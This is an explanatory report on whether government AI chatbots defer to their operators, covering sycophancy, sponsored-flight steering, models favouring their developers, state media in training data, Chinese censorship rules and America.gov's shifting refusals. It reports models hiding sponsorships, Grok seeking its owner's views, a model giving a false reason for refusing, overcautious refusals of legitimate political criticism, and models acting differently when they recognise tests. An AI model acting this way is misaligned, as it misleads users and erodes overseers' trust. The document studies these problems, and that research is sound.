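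On average, sycophancy could bias a government chatbot's answers either for or against the government. People who ask about a failing service are often annoyed with it, so the net effect might be unfavourable to the government. If loyal and suspicious users were equally common, the average answer could look balanced even though almost everyone received a slanted one.

### When the operator drops a hint

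An operator can explicitly instruct a model to favour the operator, even with a mild instruction. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, prioritising airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

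Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates were 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer versions have since replaced these models. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to people who seemed well off and 49% of the time to people who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. They stated no false facts about either flight, but when they mentioned the sponsored one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. A government chatbot with a similar hint in its system prompt might therefore pass every fact-check. Asked about hospital waits, it could bring up the new treatment centres, get every number right, and never mention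 that its instructions favoured good news.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every condition, often more than 90% of the time. Instructing a model to be impartial therefore does not guarantee that it will be, and an operator would have to test whether the instruction worked.

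Users may be able to protect themselves, though most will not know that they need to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiments with 12 models and found that a short request from the user, about 30 tokens (just over 20 words), removed the preference for sponsored flights in all of them. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. A citizen could try something similar by asking for a table of the official figures for each of the past five years, which leaves the chatbot less room to choose which figures to show.

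### When the model has a role

A system prompt can also shape answers just by giving the model an identity, such as "You are the government's assistant". In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) studied how much difference one such line can make. They gave models the names of two AI systems and a list of good and bad words, and asked the models to put one of the names after each word.

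On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each matched between 87% and 98% of the words in their own favour, putting good words with their own name and bad words with a rival's. But when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers, which did not tell the model its name, the figure was close to 50%, the rate expected by chance. Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT raised the figure to more than 90%. A false line that identified it as a competitor reversed the preference almost completely. Gemini 2.0 Flash reacted less consistently. When given a false identity, it stopped preferring itself to GPT but did not prefer GPT.

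The preference therefore depended on the name in the prompt, regardless of which company had built the model. Lehr and colleagues then told the models to be neutral and unbiased, but Gemini's bias did not change. The experiment shows that a system prompt can produce favourable treatment without requesting it, although sorting words is very different from explaining an audit, and being told "You are Gemini" differs from being told whom one works for.

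A test by Liang and colleagues comes closer to a government assistant's position. They told models to represent both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests. Unsupported claims rose by about 26 percentage points for both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and true but misleading statements rose by almost 10 points for GPT-4o mini. These models are now old, and another AI model scored the answers. People who rated some of the same answers often disagreed about what was misleading.

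### When the model infers what the operator wants

The best-known case of deference without an apparent instruction involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, days after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

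xAI's own explanation, which Willison quoted on 15 July, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Knowing that xAI had made it, the model then searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the system prompt to stop this, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported.

A government chatbot could go wrong in the same way. If someone asked, "What do you think of the new housing rules?", a model that knew the housing ministry ran it might search for the minister's speeches and present the minister's argument as its own answer. Users discovered the problem with Grok because they could see its searches. A model that reached the same conclusion without searching would leave much less evidence.

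### How models treat their own developers

The largest test of corporate loyalty had to look for that kind of hidden effect. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of the companies' models to discuss them, using 25 differently worded prompts. Other models then scored how favourable each reply was. Some scandals are worse than others, and some models are milder in general. To adjust for both, the analysis estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to that company than expected from their replies about its competitors and from the competitors' models' replies about it.

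On a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 1 (total loyalty), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. All four results were far too consistent to be due to chance. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism. An average of 0.05 would be very hard to notice in a single conversation, but it could add up over millions.

Smaller studies have mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models read a social media post that tagged an AI company and estimate the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, GPT-5.5's was unaffected when it tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 4% lower when it tagged Google. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from the same three companies to rank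 AI products. All three companies' models ranked their own company's products higher than benchmark scores justified, by 0.2 positions on average, and OpenAI's did so most. Google's models favoured Google in this study but not in the other two, so a model that passes one loyalty test may fail another.

Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes of a model's loyalty to its developer. A company might deliberately train its models to protect the company, it might do so by accident (for example, by including its employees' writing in the training data), or a model might develop the tendency independently. The first two apply less to a government that buys its model from a company, because the developer had no particular reason to train the model to favor that customer. In GOV.UK Chat, loyalty to the developer would matter mainly for questions about Anthropic, such as whether the government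 got good value from the contract.

Among the four companies with a measurable effect, the newest and most capable models were the least loyal. The problem may be fading, but newer models are also better at recognising tests and may behave differently when they recognise one.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model defers to a government that deploys it. The closest studies vary something other than the deployer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) pairs requests for help opposing a proposal by the Chinese government with identical requests about the Italian government. This comparison can show whether a model protects one government more than another, but not whether it would protect whichever government deployed it. Fu and colleagues gave models political identities through the system prompt, but these were types of American voter,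 not governments.

A model that treats governments fairly in an ordinary test may not do so in a government chatbot. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on qualities such as culture and democracy, either directly or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models' choices differed significantly between settings in 37% of cases, though none of the settings was a public service.

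Some evidence suggests that government chatbots would defer to the governments that deploy them. A mild hint was enough to make models promote expensive flights, and a one-line statement of identity was enough to reverse a preference. But government chatbots are usually instructed to answer from official documents, which limits what they can add, and several companies' models don't favor even their own maker. Whether government chatbots defer to their deployers needs to be tested directly.

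### A two-by-two design

An experiment could separate sycophancy from deference by varying the user's stated loyalty and the named operator. The user would say either "I support this government" or "I don't trust this government", and the system prompt would name either the government or an independent charity as the operator. Everything else would stay the same, including the question, such as "Why have waits for driving tests grown?" The assistant would always receive the same documents, including the agency's figures, the minister's explanation and the auditor's criticism. Setting the experiment in an invented country would reduce the influence of anything the model had learned about real parties in training.

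Judges who could not see the user's statement or the operator's name would score each answer. A score of 0 would mean that the answer matched the documents, a positive score that it was kinder to the government than they justified, and a negative score that it was harsher. These invented scores show what each combination of tendencies would look like:

| Tendency | Government runs it, loyal user | Government runs it, suspicious user | Charity runs it, loyal user | Charity runs it, suspicious user |
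|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophancy only | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Deference only | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, acting separately | +5 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Deference that overrides suspicion | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 |

The average gap between loyal and suspicious users measures sycophancy, and the average gap between the two operators measures deference. When the two tendencies act separately, the gaps are 6 points and 2 points. The tendencies partly cancel out for the suspicious user of the government's chatbot, whose answer scores −1. A journalist who tested the chatbot only with hostile questions could easily conclude that it was almost neutral, while loyal users were getting answers that scored +5.

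In the last row, the chatbot agrees with loyal users whoever runs it, but keeps to the government's position with suspicious users when the government runs it. Fu and colleagues' results make this pattern less likely than the one in the row above. In the five models they tested with assigned political identities, the identity shifted the model's overall position but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users could move it. If a government's name works like a political identity, sycophancy toward the user and deference to the government should mostly add together.

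The design needs one more comparison, because a model might be more cautious about criticising anyone when it speaks for a public body. The researchers could ask the same questions about a neighbouring country with an identical record. The cause would be deference if the government's chatbot were gentle only with its own government, and that general caution if it were gentle with both countries.

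They could then strengthen the system prompt in steps, first naming the government as the operator, then calling the model the government's assistant, and finally asking it to present the government's record favourably. If the scores rose only at the last step, outsiders could see the cause by reading the published system prompt. If the scores rose as soon as the prompt named the government, outsiders would find only a name in the prompt and could detect the slant only from the model's answers.

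Detecting effects as small as the ones Finke and Casper found would require hundreds of questions in many wordings. But researchers would not need a government's permission, because many of the models that governments buy are also sold to the public. They could not copy GOV.UK Chat exactly while its prompts remain private, so the Government Digital Service is better placed to run the experiment on the real system, by changing the operator's name in a test version.

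## State influence on what language models learn

Changing the operator's name between test versions of a model would not reveal the effects of its training, because every version would share them. A state can influence training by filling the public text of a language with its own media, or by regulating what models may say. Fear of state penalties can also lead companies to restrict their own models. Most of the evidence comes from commercial models, and much of it concerns China.

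### Tracing state media in training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the open web. Many independent newspapers charge readers or block the software that collects text, while state media are usually free. A government that publishes a great deal and censors its critics can therefore influence models without having thought about AI.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in China. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They then looked for the same wording in nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, a public dataset used to train language models.

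Their software scored each pair of documents on how many five-word sequences they shared, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A score of 0.2 counted as a match, because human readers generally suspected copying at that level. For example, two documents that each contained 100 different sequences would match if they shared 20 of them.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this text just by excluding those sites.

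Companies rarely reveal what they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues tested what text the models had memorized. They chose 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, gave models the first ten words and asked for the rest. Five Claude and GPT models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The models' training data therefore probably included the state's wording.

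State media can make up a far larger share of the text in a smaller language than in a larger one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that they accounted for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

### What state media did to the answers

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages.

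After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. The researchers then asked the original model and the versions trained on 64,000 documents, "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

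The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Companies also train commercial models on far more text, in ways that outsiders cannot reproduce. For those models, the researchers reasoned that a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so if state media affect its answers, the effect should be stronger in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language had been used for each. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions were not about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. An AI judge found a similar gap for newer and larger models, with rates such as 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The research team has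 since repeated the comparison with current models, and the gap remains.

The effect also appears outside China. The researchers asked models about 37 other countries, each home to more than 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the regime than answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

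This result is a correlation, and people may write about their governments differently for reasons other than state control. Waight and colleagues accept that the result of each of their studies could have another explanation, but argue that state media control best explains the results together. The training experiment makes the argument much stronger, because it shows that scripted news can cause the change.

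Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. Russia's propaganda network may be an exception. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on developing a multilingual model, cites investigations of a pro-Russian network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed mainly to get its articles into AI training data rather than attract readers.

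TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian-language text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses views that differ from the government's. This should reduce the Kremlin's influence on the model, but it also requires a developer to decide which governments' media to treat as propaganda. A company that filtered only media from its own country's rivals would introduce a different slant.

### China's rules for AI services

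China also regulates models directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, explains that these rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The last category could arguably include a true account of a failing hospital.

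Companies must also ensure that their training data is lawful, screen out illegal content, and retrain their models against it. Before launch, any service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

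The regulator checks whether companies comply. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. The rules therefore affect both what a model learns and which answers its users see.

### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

To study the possible effect of these rules, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most models every question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

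Chinese and American models differed less in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, meaning they omitted or contradicted the key facts, but the rate was about 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models in that comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned democracy campaigner who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Other wrong answers were evasive, such as one about internet censorship that said the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention its system for blocking foreign websites.

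Two comparisons suggest that the rules matter more than the training text. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger, which would be surprising if Chinese text were the main cause. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of skill cannot explain most of the refusals.

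ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and it was the only one whose tested version was released before the rules took effect. But its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu did not observe the same model with and without the rules, so they do not claim to prove that the rules caused the refusals.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but academic researchers have reached similar conclusions. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it examined, using software that distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy.

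A smaller comparison, Zhang's *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025), shows very clear selective refusal by Chinese chatbots, though it used only a few prompts on each subject. DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie gave favourable answers when asked how Xi's leadership had contributed to China's global rise, but did not answer when asked how his rule had affected free speech. ChatGPT and Claude answered both questions.

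### Assistants in states that restrict criticism

Many Chinese local governments have adopted DeepSeek's models since early 2025, some of them for public services. If a city's assistant passes on the model's answers unchanged, it will probably refuse some political questions too. But Pan and Xu tested the models directly, and Zhang tested commercial chatbots, so neither study shows how a local government's chatbot answers residents. Zhang cites an experiment in which government chatbots in China made people more willing to take part in online consultation. This could benefit citizens even if the chatbots avoid some subjects.

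A local assistant might still be fairly frank about everyday failures. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, Pan and two colleagues found that censors allowed much criticism of the government but suppressed posts that could lead to collective action. By the same logic, an assistant might confirm that a bus route has been unreliable for months but refuse to discuss a protest about it. Central leaders might also want it to report local failures, while city officials would have reasons to hide them.

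In Russia, fear of penalties has made commercial assistants avoid even questions that officials wanted them to answer. The Moscow Times reported in 2024 that assistants from Yandex and VKontakte would not discuss the status of occupied eastern Ukraine or the killing of civilians in Bucha. Yandex's head of AI development said that if the company had "answered badly", the state would most likely have banned its assistant.

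Officials criticized this caution. Former president Dmitry Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" after it avoided questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets. A member of the presidential human rights council said children should get one answer about Bucha, not two competing accounts. A company that does not know exactly what the state will punish may find it safest to refuse to discuss the whole subject, including questions whose official answer would please the government.

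### The Oversight Board's test

A state's restrictions may also affect what models do for people in other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten commercial models from six companies. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust. The Board's researchers treated Meta's model the same way as the other nine.

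In March 2026 the researchers sent each model seven types of request. Two asked for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. The other two asked the model to justify violence or joke about it. The requests covered five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that generally do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

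In each place, the researchers asked about four targets, including a named leader and the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. They wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, where criticising any of these governments is legal. Of 14,000 planned requests, 13,524 received a response.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. But the models differed greatly:

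| Requests for political criticism refused | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten models | 14% | 34% |

Google made both Gemini models, but only one protected restrictive governments. Learning from the web therefore does not make the gap unavoidable, and developers can probably remove it.

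Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all five flyers requested against each of Donald Trump and King Charles, but refused every request for flyers against Xi, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. It sometimes responded that it did not make such flyers about any political leader, which was untrue. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that models' explanations are not reliable evidence of why they refused.

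Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models declined 41% of the opinion questions about both groups and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. The models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in the restrictive places, compared with 12% for the permissive places.

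Concern for safety may also explain some of the refusals to write flyers. The request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, and the models probably could not tell that the user was in Australia. A model might reasonably have assumed that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok and risk prison. The models generally refused less often when asked for limericks, which had no connection with a protest. But a cautious model could have written the flyer and added a warning, and a refusal helps the government whatever the reason.

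Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on the study and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond. Tang reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also did not answer questions about the *Nature* study. Their explanations would have been useful because the Board could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, later training or deliberate policy.

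The study's main result also depends on only two prompts. Repeating them thousands of times shows how consistently the models respond to those prompts, but not how they would respond to different wording. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places after adjusting for differences between models, places and targets. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

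Most importantly for government chatbots, the Board prompted models for criticism rather than facts. A model that refuses to write a flyer against a health minister may still report that hospital waits have risen. GPT-4o, for example, answered all of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics, including those on subjects that China censors. The Board's refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would withhold facts such as hospital waiting times.

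### What a government gets when it buys a model

A model bought by a government in a country with a free press may criticise that government readily, because it has learned from years of critical reporting. If so, any slant in the government's chatbot is more likely to come from later steps, such as the choice of documents or the system prompt. Most of the evidence supports this, but some suggests the opposite.

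In the Board's tests, most models fulfilled nearly all requests for criticism about permissive places. Grok 4 Fast gave a favourable opinion of American authorities in only 3% of its answers. Waight and colleagues' comparison of 37 countries also found no sign that models favour the governments of countries with free media when answering in those countries' languages. But the comparison left out Britain and the United States because so many English speakers live elsewhere, and it compared answers in two languages without checking either against the facts.

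Some models are reluctant to criticise any government. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 47.5% of the Board's requests for criticism of authorities in Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. A ministry that bought such a model might get a chatbot wary of complaints about public services, even if nobody had told it to be. The Board also warns that customers may find it hard to override a model's built-in restrictions.

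A state can also influence chatbots in a free neighbouring country that shares its language. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on scripted news in the simplified characters used in mainland China, the effect spread most strongly to questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. An official Taiwanese chatbot could therefore pick up Beijing's views, and an Estonian one might pick up Moscow's when answering in Russian. Neither slant would favour the government running the chatbot. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places, and such refusals would protect Taiwan's own government.

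In small languages, official information can strongly influence what models learn even without censorship. In a brief study of vaccination schedules, which differ between countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also influence models' answers. This influence is helpful when a parent asks when a child's next vaccination is due, but it might be less so if a health ministry's account of its own record dominated the available text in the same way.

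Democracies can also pressure developers. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement against companies that secretly train models to include "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the commission's concern speculative, unlike the problem the Board found. A rule against distortion could make answers more accurate. But if companies thought officials would treat unwelcome facts as ideological, some might avoid the subject, as Yandex did.

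Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China could unintentionally spread Chinese censorship by building on Chinese models. A foreign government that used such a model could do the same, but the chatbot would not necessarily defer to that government. In the Board's tests, DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable opinions of Chinese authorities in 84% of its answers, but of Turkish authorities in only 2%. A Turkish ministry that used the model might get a chatbot that protected the Chinese government but still criticised Turkey's.

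How readily a model criticises the government that bought it may make little difference once the chatbot is running. An instruction to answer only from official guidance, like the one in GOV.UK Chat's app pilot, should reduce the influence of both foreign propaganda and independent reporting. Officials could test the effect of their own additions by asking the original model and the finished chatbot the same question about a failing service. If only the original model mentioned the failure, the cause would be something the government had added.

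## How America.gov's answers changed after launch

Outsiders saw only the finished chatbot on America.gov, so they could not make that comparison. President Trump launched it on 29 September 2026, and within hours it stopped answering some questions about his false claims. Over the next day and a half, reporters found that it answered such questions, refused them, and then answered them again. Several news organisations recorded the changes, but none could establish the cause.

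### The first answers

The National Design Studio, a White House unit led by Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, built America.gov. Trump signed an executive order about the site on launch day, as Dellinger reported in *Trump Airbnb-ifies Government Services with AI-Powered America.gov* (2026). Until 2027, the site will only provide information. It uses two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*. The government does not appear to have explained which model answers which questions.

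The Associated Press tested the chatbot on launch day and published the results in a report that ABC News carried as *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot replied that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed" the outcome. Asked about a third term, it cited the constitutional limit and noted that Trump had already won twice.

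America.gov also replied that recent warming was "largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions", although Trump has called climate change a hoax. The answer cited federal climate-science pages. A report posted on the Energy Department's climate page reaches a very different conclusion, so the search probably missed that page or ranked others higher.

In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026), Judd Legum, who writes the newsletter Popular Information, checked the president's recent speeches against the chatbot. Trump had claimed that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Joe Biden. Legum reported that the chatbot's answer contradicted this and that the data showed 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, a procedure for family farmers. That figure covers only one year and one procedure, but it is far too low to fit Trump's claim.

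The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported that the chatbot's answers on its first day generally followed government records, even when the records contradicted the administration. If anyone tried before launch to make the chatbot repeat the president's claims, they largely failed.

### Two days of refusals and reversals

The chatbot began refusing some questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When AP's reporters asked about the 2020 election again, it replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same response to questions about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions, which are matters of public record.

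Other reporters saw refusals at different times. Avery Lotz and her colleagues at Axios compared answers from several states for *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026). CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale repeated his launch-day questions on Wednesday, and Raw Story reported his results in *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The French news agency AFP also ran tests.

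| Tester | Tuesday 29 September | Wednesday 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| AP, via ABC News | Answered on election fraud, climate and a third term, then refused on the election, impeachment and convictions | No tests reported |
| Legum | Answered on grocery prices in the morning, refused in the afternoon, answered similar questions by evening | No tests reported |
| Axios, via Lotz | Answered on the election, the 6 January attack and Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused some staff in the morning and answered others, then answered Lotz again by late afternoon |
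| CNN, via Raw Story | Answered on the election, inflation and other subjects | Refused on the election, inflation and "numerous other topics" |
| AFP, via The Straits Times | Answered on election fraud | Refused on election fraud, answered on inflation |

The Axios results were the most mixed. At about 9:15 on Wednesday morning, Lotz asked who had won in 2020, and the chatbot replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but when a colleague in Arkansas asked the same question, the chatbot answered that Biden had won.

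Dale and AFP reported different results from asking the chatbot about inflation on Wednesday. Dale reported that it would no longer say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. When AFP asked about Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden, the chatbot replied that the claim was "not supported by the official CPI [consumer price index] record". The questions differed slightly, and the reporters may have asked them hours apart.

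In AFP's test, the chatbot corrected the president using only official statistics, citing a price series that began long before Trump or Biden took office. The figures came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose head Trump had dismissed the year before. The bureau's data also clearly answered Legum's question about grocery prices, but the chatbot refused to answer it for part of Tuesday.

### The case against the White House

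Some reports blamed the White House for the change. Fortune published the AP report, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), under a headline that said the White House had made the chatbot stop answering. The text gives no evidence for this. AP's reporters wrote only that the site "began modifying its answers".

Raw Story used "reprogrammed" in its headline, based on Dale's more careful statement that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot. Legum wrote that someone had censored it. Dale and Legum both inferred this from the difference between earlier and later answers, and neither cited an official, a document or a copy of the chatbot's instructions.

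AFP called the cause unclear, and Axios reported that nobody could identify it without knowing how the government had configured the site. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that buys technology for much of the federal government, did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails.

The White House neither admitted nor denied a change. On Tuesday, after Dale asked about the answers that contradicted Trump, it replied that America.gov would "continue to be updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). It sent Axios a similar statement promising "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The promise of updates could be a hint that officials planned to remove those answers, or it could be a routine statement about new software.

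### Five possible causes

An edit to the system prompt or a guardrail would explain why the chatbot stopped answering questions on several subjects at once. An official could have added a line telling the models to decline political questions, and the change would have taken effect as soon as the site loaded the new version. The strongest evidence for this is that Dale found the chatbot refusing to discuss many subjects it had discussed the day before.

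The wording of the refusals also suggests a written rule. On Wednesday the chatbot used the phrase "I do not provide political commentary" with both Axios and AFP. That repetition is more likely if the models were following an instruction or the site was using a standard reply. But the rule could have been there from the start, and the models could have applied it inconsistently.

A single permanent edit would not explain why answers returned on Tuesday evening and again on Wednesday afternoon. Officials might have reversed the edit or tried several versions. Engineers also often release a change to some servers before others, so users in New Jersey and Arkansas could have received different versions at the same time.

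Chance could explain some of the variation. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, told Axios that some factual questions may fall on the edge of what a model classifies as too political. For example, a guardrail might score each question from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.7. If "Who won the 2020 election?" scored 0.68 on one occasion and 0.72 on the next, the chatbot would answer it the first time and refuse it the second, even though nobody had changed anything.

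Asking the same question many times can show whether a chatbot has changed or its answers just vary by chance. Suppose a tester asks a question 20 times in the morning and gets no refusals, then asks it 20 times in the afternoon and gets 12. If the chance of refusal had stayed the same all day, all 12 refusals would fall in the afternoon in only about one in 44,000 such tests. None of the reporters published repeated tests, and they had good reason to publish the most striking answers they got.

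Using two models could also produce conflicting answers at the same time. If the site sent Lotz's question to Gemini and her colleague's to Grok, the models might have interpreted the same instruction differently. A change in how the site divided questions between the models, perhaps because of heavy traffic on launch day, could then have increased refusals even if nobody edited the instructions. The site's records should show which model wrote each answer. Outsiders could put the same questions to the public versions of Gemini and Grok, but those have different instructions.

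Changes in America.gov's answers are harder to interpret because, according to the site, it may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. If it also stores refusals, one chance refusal could reach everyone who asked the same question in that period and look like a new policy. An old answer could also hide a real change for up to two hours. Storage alone can't explain the first refusal, because a model or guardrail must produce a reply before the site can store it.

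The wording of the question affected the answers in some of Axios's tests. A tester in Jacksonville, Florida, got different responses when asking who had won the election and then who had won according to federal sources. Asking for official sources did not always help, since the chatbot refused a question about what was in government documents about 6 January. In other cases, the same person repeated the same question and got a different result, which wording cannot explain.

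An edit is the most likely cause of at least some of the refusals, because Dale saw so many subjects change together. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the other causes could also have contributed. A dated history of the instructions would show whether anyone changed them while Trump was speaking. Logs for individual questions could show which model replied, whether it was a stored reply, and which rule, if any, blocked an answer. The government controls all these records, and nobody can now rerun the chatbot as it was on 29 September.

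Proof of an edit would not establish the motive. Officials might have wanted to protect the president, or they might have decided that a chatbot for public services should not discuss any politician. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the answers could vary by chance, but that the guardrails might also be aligning them with what the president or his party wanted. None of the launch-week reports covers whether the chatbot also refused to discuss Bill Clinton's impeachment when it refused to discuss Trump's, which would help clarify the motive.

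### America.gov since October

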